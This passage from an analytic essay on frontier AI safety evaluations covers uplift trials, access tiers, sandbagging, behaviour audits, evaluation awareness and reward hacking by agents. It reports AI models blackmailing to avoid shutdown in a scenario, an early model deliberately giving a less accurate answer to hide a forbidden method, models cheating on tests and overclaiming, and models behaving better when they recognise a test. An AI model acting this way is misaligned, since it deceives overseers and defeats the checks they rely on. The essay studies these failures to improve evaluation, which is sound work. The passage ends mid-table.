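The protocol test is an uplift trial, the kind of comparison METR suggests running with volunteers. Anthropic recruited biologists with no background in weapons and gave them 16 hours each. Twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 and counted critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The Mythos group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. In an earlier trial, a group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 is probably no less helpful in virology than Opus 4.5, so the gap between the two Opus groups gives some idea of how much these averages can vary with groups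 of ten and slightly different conditions.

Mythos Preview passed nearly all the tests that it took alone and failed the ones that involved people writing full plans. Experts who questioned it directly gave a mixed assessment. They found that it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but that it tended to choose elaborate methods over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established steps, and developed a user's bad idea instead of objecting to it. Several thought it helped users most in the fields they knew least, but one warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

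Anthropic was not confident whether the model crossed the threshold for known weapons, and applied the protections that threshold requires. It judged that the model did not cross the threshold for new weapons.

### From Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, released on 9 June as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, reaches the same two conclusions less confidently. The company called its judgement on new weapons "much less clear" than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

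Anyone relying on the threshold as published in April would have expected a different verdict, because it covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic had already conceded that, read literally, those words covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because all of them made such teams more productive. It said that it meant something more like constant access to a world-leading expert and that it would probably revise the text, which it had done by August. Anthropic announced this reading before it released Mythos 5, so it did not invent the reading to let that model through.

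In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. More importantly, Anthropic now had filters it trusted enough to offer the public the same underlying model under the name Fable 5. It kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September and for version 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

Version 5.2 was a larger step in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3%. The biology results were mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two exercises with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce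 the reports, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, and most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans would probably not work.

Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but objects that the company has not said how much higher the results would have had to be to change its decision. He also doubts that this method will catch a sudden jump in advance. His objection is fair for the 5.2 results as he quotes them, but applies less to the April tests, which did have marks to compare results against, though Anthropic treated even those as signals to weigh rather than as triggers.

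### How access tiers work

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, but the tiers differ in the safeguards around the model and in who may use it. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise certain kinds of text, inspect requests to Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained at the first release that the system sends a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic says that for most uses of Fable 5.2, flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

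For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorted requests into prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm; high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as developing an exploit; and common uses with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws. It planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones in general releases. The biology filters at first blocked far too many requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% but still barred fields such as virology and toxicology.

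Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for fewer restrictions, and exemptions can be limited to one field. i-SCOOP described a planned programme that would give biology researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. Anthropic also keeps traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse that no single request reveals. Because the model runs on machines that Anthropic controls or supervises, the company can withdraw it. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended both versions on 12 June after a US government directive. The company later restored them.

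All this depends on the filters catching dangerous requests, the fallback model being too weak to do much harm, the company vetting applicants well, and approved users keeping outsiders away. Of these, Anthropic has tested the filters the most. After its own staff, outside testers and bug bounty participants attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the company judged them extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

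The approved users were the weak point in April. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* relays a Bloomberg report that members of a small private online group reached Mythos Preview through an Anthropic vendor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment. Reuters reported that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. If these accounts are right, the intruders did not have to defeat any of the model's safeguards, and they would have met few, because Anthropic had chosen to monitor its partners' requests without blocking them so that defenders could work freely.

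The number of approved users matters for the same reason. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Project Glasswing had about 50 organisations in June, and that Anthropic then added roughly 150. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider gain access, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, with 50 organisations, and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but at any plausible rate, a tier that adds many organisations needs better security at each of them to keep the overall risk from rising.

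A tier can also go out of date. In September, Anthropic reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. Opus 5.5, a cheaper everyday model on general sale, scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on CyScenarioBench, reaching 67.6% with its safeguards off. Restrictions therefore have to depend on what a model can do rather than on its name, and Anthropic now requires security teams to apply for Opus 5.5's advanced cyber abilities too.

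Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose taking the design of tiers away from developers and creating three tiers. Models for learning would have deliberately limited ability and be open to everyone, even anonymously. Models for exploration would serve research and business, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as ability rises. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use. A public body would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these indicated.

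On a plain reading, Toh and Jain's scheme would bar the public from Fable 5.2, because the model's general ability is at the frontier even with the cyber and biology filters on. Under the scheme, good safeguards can relax the conditions within a tier but can't move a system to a lower tier, whereas Anthropic's practice assumes that they can. Anthropic's approach gives ordinary users much more and is better if the filters hold. If they fail, Toh and Jain's scheme is safer, though it would deny a very capable model to millions of people who would never misuse it.

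### The inability argument

When a developer releases a model without special safeguards in some area, it usually relies on an argument that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it says its models do not cross the threshold for new biological weapons. The full argument needs five premises.

1. A model that could do the dangerous task would pass the tests.
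2. The testers brought out the model's full ability.
3. The model did not deliberately perform worse than it could.
4. The released version is no more capable than the tested one.
5. The model failed the tests.

These five premises imply that the released model can't do the dangerous task. Testers can usually settle the last premise by looking at the scores, so the disputes are about the other four. Small doubts about each add up. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 60%. The conclusion could still be true, but the argument would no longer give a strong reason to believe it.

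### From the test to the real task

A test that is easier than the real task suits this argument, because a model that fails the test will probably fail the real task too. The virology protocol trial is easier in that it asks only for a written plan, and Anthropic stresses that even experts find it difficult to carry out a perfect plan. But the trial is also harder in some ways, because participants had 16 hours and no laboratory, whereas a real team would have months and could find and correct a critical failure by experiment. The average of 4.3 critical failures therefore shows that the model does not deliver a working protocol in two days, but it is weaker evidence about what a team with more time and a laboratory could do.

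The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models or only the internet. Together, the tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic material. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet-only group. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

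The trial weakens the assumption that a model with high scores on written virology tests will make a novice dangerous. Most participants who had strong models still failed at the lab work. But the trial is limited evidence that models can't help novices. So few people finished in either group (four and five, judging by the percentages) that a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with a model to six points better. The results are therefore compatible with a model nearly doubling the completion rate. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for Mythos 5.2.

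### Elicitation

To draw out Mythos Preview's ability, Anthropic tested versions with the safeguards removed, gave them search and research tools, rewrote prompts after studying failures, and reported the highest score any checkpoint achieved on the automated biology tests. It also had the model write five virology protocols on its own, to see whether the human participants were limiting its performance. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the participants' 4.3, which suggests that clumsy use of the model was not the main cause of the failures.

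Other results show how easily elicitation can miss some of a model's ability. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a piece of code. Opus 4.6 sped it up 190-fold with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and 427-fold with an experimental one. On Anthropic's scale, a 200-fold speed-up corresponds to eight hours of a skilled person's work and a 300-fold speed-up to forty, so changing the scaffold moved the model from just below the eight-hour mark to well above the forty-hour mark. Anthropic also found that a bug had limited models that can handle a million tokens of text to 200,000 in these tests, but fixing it changed no decision.

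Time and equipment also limit what tests can show. Outside testers who studied Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research had so little time that they called their results a lower bound. In the biology exercises for version 5.2, teams had serious problems with the product and its tools, and some of these problems may have had nothing to do with the model's ability. An attacker who fixed such problems would get more out of the model than the teams did.

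Testers can't rule out a better method, but they can report how much their last few improvements added. If better tools and longer runs have stopped raising the score, the model is less likely to have much hidden capability. Scores on Mythos Preview's cyber tests were still rising when the testers stopped, so those tests could support a claim that the model was dangerous, but not that it had reached its limit.

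### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Until recently, evaluators could safely assume that models weren't doing this, since a model that can't recognise a test or plan around it can't fake a failure. That assumption now needs defending. An early version of Mythos Preview obtained the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate, to hide what it had done. This was one of a handful of cases, and Anthropic saw no clear cases in the final version, but it shows that the model could deliberately give a worse answer for a strategic reason.

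Testers look for unexplained dips in a model's scores, which can be a sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors on nearly every automated biology test, but worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 at designing DNA that evades the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. Sandbagging could explain a dip on one of the most dangerous tasks, but so could chance or an unsuitable scaffold. The other dangerous tasks showed no such pattern, and a model trying to appear harmless would probably not have scored 0.94 on a long virology task.

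That argument helps rule out crude sandbagging on a whole subject, but it is weaker against a model that holds back only on the few tests that would move it into a higher tier. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was often aware of being evaluated and did not always mention this in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning is not enough to detect sandbagging. The alternatives are to examine the model's internal activity or to train it further on the task, which makes holding back harder because training rewards success.

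### The version tested and the version released

Long tests take weeks, and training continues while they run. Anthropic ran its human biology trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot, and argued that this was safe because the snapshot and the released model scored similarly on automated tests. Comparing scores is a reasonable check, but it is weak when the scores are close to the maximum, because two models of quite different ability can both score around 0.9.

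A developer can also change a system's ability without changing the weights, which led to a dispute in March 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card, but released GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version, without its own. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI had released probably the world's most capable model for many risky tasks without published safety tests. They had noticed the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the previous Pro model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which did considerably better than they had expected. OpenAI had also released that model without a system card, in December 2025.

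According to a prominent correction added later, the practice went back at least to o3-pro, others had already complained about it, and the Pro "models" were probably GPT-5.4 Thinking and its predecessors with scaffolding that runs many attempts in parallel and picks the best. Based on OpenAI's statement about o3-pro, a commenter suggested that OpenAI probably thinks its own scaffolding can't make a model unsafe if the model is safe to release even to someone who builds malicious scaffolding around it.

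This answer is sound only if the tests of the underlying model included scaffolding of similar strength. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten. With 16 independent attempts and a reliable way of recognising a success, its chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Recognising a success is easy for a software exploit, which either works or doesn't, but much harder for a biology protocol, so the gain there would be smaller. OpenAI tested the Pro version of GPT-5 for biology because the ordinary version was close to the High threshold and parallel attempts could raise its scores.

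Mahajan and the co-author therefore still recommended that outsiders test such systems soon after release. They didn't think that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, and they acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested it privately. They still object that outsiders can't tell when OpenAI considers a Pro version different enough to need its own tests, which is a narrower complaint than their title and, I think, harder to answer.

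When a model's weights are open, the developer can't control how the version people use differs from the version that was tested. Anyone can download the model, retrain it, connect it to tools and pass the result on. Toh and Jain collect evidence on how little it takes to strip out safety training. One group did it to a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. A model that passed its evaluation can therefore have any number of derivatives that would have failed, and nobody tests those before use. Toh and Jain conclude that the evaluation provides little information about the derivatives.

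That is right for tests of refusals and filters, but too strong for capability tests. If a developer has already tested the model with its safeguards removed, a derivative that only refuses less is no more capable than the version tested. The danger comes from derivatives that have gained new abilities from specialised training data or better tools. A developer can anticipate some of these gains by training the model on dangerous tasks before publishing the weights, but it can't withdraw the weights if someone else later gets better results.

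### When the model passes the tests

The inability argument also fails when the model passes the tests. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Mythos Preview did so well on these tasks that they could no longer rule this out, and the company had to turn to other evidence.

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. Staff also estimated that it made them about four times as productive. An index combining many benchmarks showed Anthropic's progress accelerating by a factor of between 1.9 and 4.3, depending on where the company divided the period. Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers, based on interviews whose details it would not publish.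 The Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing senior staff, but the company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Outsiders have even less reason for confidence because they can't examine the most important evidence. By November, Mowshowitz was disputing the same decision about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

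Developers can also respond to weak evidence by assuming the worse case. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did the same in August 2025, treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

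This precautionary tiering reverses the burden of proof. If a model stays in the lower tier until tests show that it belongs in the higher one, poor tests keep it there. gentic.news describes this as a structural bias towards "not crossed" and suggests intermediate warning levels to counteract it. The precautionary rule instead moves a model up when tests are poor, which leads to more unnecessary restrictions, such as the biology blocks that Anthropic had to cut back in August.

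Both companies took this step when the higher tier required only filters and better security, so they could still release the models. Anthropic likewise added protections to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to keep them from helping with new weapons, while saying that the model had not crossed that threshold. A developer would give up much more by taking this precaution if the higher tier meant a long delay, and the Opus 4 and GPT-5 releases don't show what a developer would do then.

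Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, its safety case has to rest on how the model tends to behave and on the measures that would prevent harm. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report makes such a case about the risk that a model might act against the company's wishes in high-stakes work. One of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others are about how likely various kinds of misalignment are and whether Anthropic would prevent the resulting harm. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its measures would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere and that nobody had noticed. Its case therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, which capability tests can't establish.

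## Testing how a model behaves in simulated settings

Evidence about misalignment comes largely from testing how models behave in simulated settings. In a scenario Anthropic published in 2025, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

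### How testers build a behaviour test

The scenario has to contain a conflict, because testing a model that has nothing to gain from misbehaving provides little evidence of what it would do if it had something to gain. In the email scenario, the model's assigned goal conflicts with the company's right to switch it off, and the model has an unethical way to resolve the conflict.

In a simulated office, a script or a second language model supplies the emails, plays the colleagues and makes up a result each time the tested model uses a tool, so any threat the tested model sends reaches no real person. This holds only while the simulation stays cut off from real systems, and in some tests in 2026 it did not.

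Results differ from run to run and depend on the story as well as the model, so testers repeat the scenario and change its details. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model was partly continuing a dramatic story like those in its training data, where AIs often turn bad.

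Reading thousands of transcripts by hand would take too long, so another model usually grades them using a written scale. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, also automates most of the other steps. The tester writes a seed instruction describing what to look for. An auditor model turns it into a scenario and plays every role except the tested model's, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how concerning the behaviour was.

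Evaluators also need to check the judge's scores. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 transcripts by hand and compared several judges' scores with those labels. A judge that scored one quality at a time agreed with the human labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every quality at once. But all 65 transcripts had already been flagged for suspected test awareness, so the check was better suited to finding false alarms than cases the flagging had missed.

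A judge can also share blind spots with the model it grades. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic had partly addressed this problem in 2025, in one audit described in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, by averaging results over auditors and judges from three developers, using 111 seed instructions. Sonnet 4.5 scored as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The lead means little, because this version of the tool did not filter out implausible scenarios, which Anthropic thought could change results by around 5%.

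### The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview for the April 2026 system card used the same design on a larger scale. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, the company ran 2,300 sessions, two for each of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator model could write the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), speak as the user and make up tool results. It could also write the start of the tested model's reply, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. A judge then scored the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, covering safety, honesty, character and possible obstacles to evaluation.

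For this model, Anthropic added real computer tools inside a sandbox, including a desktop and Claude Code, its coding program. *Section 4a* of the same outside summary reports improvements on essentially all the safety measures, many of them large. The investigator needed much effort to bring out harmful behaviour, most of which involved sexual content, fake grassroots political material and questions about making illegal drugs.

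Because the investigator searches for whatever makes the model misbehave, which ordinary users don't do, these scores don't estimate how often the model will misbehave in use. Testers therefore tend to report comparisons between models. In July 2026 Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, and in September it called Mythos 5.1 a slight regression. Outside testers report their results in much the same way. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend), assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models, according to its *Scheming research*.

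Comparing a new model's audit results with those of earlier models does not show whether the earlier models were safe enough. The comparison is also fair only if the test distorts every model's behaviour to the same degree, which is doubtful because models differ in how readily they recognise tests. On Anthropic's measure, evaluation awareness rose by about 30% between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If awareness improves behaviour, a newer model can score better than an older one on the audit without behaving any better in use.

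### Telling a test from real use

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic found refusals or remarks of this kind in about 13% of its audit transcripts. In one, a simulated user repeatedly stated a strong political opinion and then reversed it, and the model objected that people don't change their minds that way. The UK government's AI Security Institute found such remarks in 16.6% of its runs with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models directly whether a setting was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. It may just have been more likely to voice a suspicion that the older models could also have formed.

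Counting remarks therefore gives a lower bound on awareness, while asking directly gives something closer to an upper bound, provided the model answers honestly. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The usual score for this task, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

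*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts, many of them from tests that developers now use in system cards. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues also found that the method can rank models wrongly. Every judge rated real conversations with Claude models as less like tests than those with other models, and the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Using one fixed set of questions for all models lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

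Models' ability to detect tests seems to grow with scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models detect tests better, following a regular curve. The ability also appears in the internal activity of models that don't mention it in their output. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on this activity in six models, and in all six it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

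Standard tests can be much easier to recognise than these averages suggest. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified its own transcripts in a fresh session. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of standard test as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were often recognisable from obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

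These figures show how badly awareness could mislead a review in the worst case. Suppose M recognises tests at the same rates, misbehaves in one in a thousand of the situations it classifies as real, and never misbehaves in those it classifies as tests. In testing, M would classify at most 1.1% of situations as real, so testers would see about one failure in 91,000 runs. In use, it would classify 94.6% of situations as real and fail about once in 1,060. The tests would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 86. A model that recognises tests could also deliberately underperform in a capability test.

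### How much awareness changes behaviour

None of the models discussed here has been shown to switch its behaviour as completely as M does in that example, but several studies found some effect. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and found strategic deception in 0% of runs, compared with up to 12% for other models. The snapshot's reasoning referred unambiguously to being in a test in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some settings, the snapshot was more honest in runs where its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested, and Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low deception rate.

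A model's awareness that it is being tested is correlated with good behaviour but may not cause it. The crudest scenarios are the easiest to recognise as tests, and they may also be the easiest to refuse. To find out whether awareness causes good behaviour, researchers have to change the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

Anthropic tried this with Sonnet 4.5 using activation steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that patterns for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Anthropic repeated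 the experiment on Opus 4.6. The result, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was a modest increase in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere.

Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested gives the most direct estimate of how that awareness affects its behavior, but the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Suppression may also make the model less alert to suspicious content, and so more gullible about harmful requests whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The estimate would then be too high. If suppression leaves some of the awareness in place, the estimate may be too low. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a model whose weights are private.

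Evaluators can instead change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, which would lower the rate even for a model that had already guessed it was in a test. Still, the same line had a large effect only on the newer model.

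The same post shows why a low cheating rate needs further checking. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 also cheated, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5.

Anthropic now reads models' internal states as part of its audits. For each transcript, an investigator with interpretability tools looks for signs that the model privately treats the situation as a test and that this shapes a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 on this measure, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate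 of the size or even the direction of the awareness's effect on behaviour. This gap is serious because, if awareness shaped choices in that many transcripts, readers can't correct the audit's results without knowing which way it pushed them.

A model's suspicions about a test can bias the result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) separates simulation awareness, the belief that the surroundings are fake, from awareness that the purpose is to test alignment. A model that thinks a server is fake may attack it because nobody will be hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is grading its conduct. In these simulated cybersecurity tests, models often wrote in one part of a transcript that the services were real and in another that they were simulated, so the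 two beliefs are hard to separate even in principle.

In 2025 Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested did not undermine the evidence that the model was highly safe. The model had behaved broadly consistently across late training, testing and pilot use, and in many of the subtler scenarios it had never mentioned testing. The second point is weak, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Pilot use is better evidence because the work was real. Anthropic ran a monitor over about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code and found no increase in concerning behaviour over earlier models. But employees doing ordinary engineering will seldom put a model in a position where it could gain from blackmail.

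### Training on cases like the test

A developer can improve a test score by training the model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately did this with three of Anthropic's tests, on blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of scenarios resembling the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% when the model was trained on nearly three times as much of this data.

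The same training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while removing little of it.

A more effective set of training data consisted of conversations in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. These conversations looked very different from the tests, but they matched the best results above with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also improved on the separate audit. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, helped in a similar way, especially when combined with stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and say they don't fully understand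 why some of the methods work.

The same low blackmail rate can thus mean two different things to a reviewer, depending on how the model was trained. Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios like the tests, but in situations far from them it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was the only other production model trained on those scenarios. Anthropic declined to publish its full results on the company's extreme scenarios because the model gave many clear signs of recognising them, and the company did not trust the results to reflect real behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 had also given many clear signs of recognising such scenarios, and Anthropic suspected at the time that this awareness came partly from training on behaviour similar to the tests. The fact that both models trained this way showed such awareness fits that suspicion, but two models are not enough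 to confirm it.

Varied scenarios are a partial remedy. A model can't pass 1,150 varied scenarios by learning three, and a developer that keeps some scenarios out of training can check whether good behaviour carries over to them. But the scenarios have to differ in substance. Haiku 4.5's suite was many close variants of three stories, and a model that recognises one variant will probably recognise them all.

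### Making tests more realistic

An obvious response to models recognising artificial tests is to make the tests more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor write several versions of each move. A copy of the tested model then criticised them and picked the version that looked most like real use. They measured success by how often the model, shown an audit and a real conversation side by side, judged the audit to be more realistic. If the model could not tell the two apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

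| Tested model | Ordinary audit | Refined audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every model still recognised the refined audits as tests most of the time, and the method depends on the tested model giving honest advice about what looks fake. But the refined audits did find different misbehaviour. In the ordinary audits, harmful requests to Sonnet 4.6 tended to be blatant, and it refused them. When the auditor hid the harm in routine work from a plausible employer, Sonnet 4.6 often complied, sometimes after flagging the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 looked better under the refined audits because they left out the crude set-ups that had led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Making the audits more realistic also meant losing some control over them, since they drifted further from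 the seed instruction.

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, test an unreleased model on real conversations that users had with the previous model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders count how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurs in these replies, to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same graders read real conversations with it, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

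The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In the categories of misbehaviour that both methods covered, when a rate changed by at least half, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. Models also showed much less awareness of being tested in replayed conversations than in alignment tests. On three measures of awareness, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones, whereas in alignment tests GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process more than 500 times as often as in real use.

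The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall, because many of them hardly changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have cut the largest error to about 2.5-fold.

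Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, and gave it the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time and a library of past tool results. A judge asked to pick the real run chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without those materials, the judge chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

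Even a perfect replay would probably miss a rare disaster, since one million conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with powers that its predecessor lacked. Replays are good for estimating how often everyday misbehaviour will occur, but a review still needs invented scenarios for the situations that matter most, and models recognise invented scenarios as tests most easily. Outsiders also lack access to the best data, which are private. Replays of a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 picked the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time.

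### Teams of agents

Nearly all these tests examine one model alone, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which their instructions forbade. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

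| What the agent saw before submitting | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that work passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
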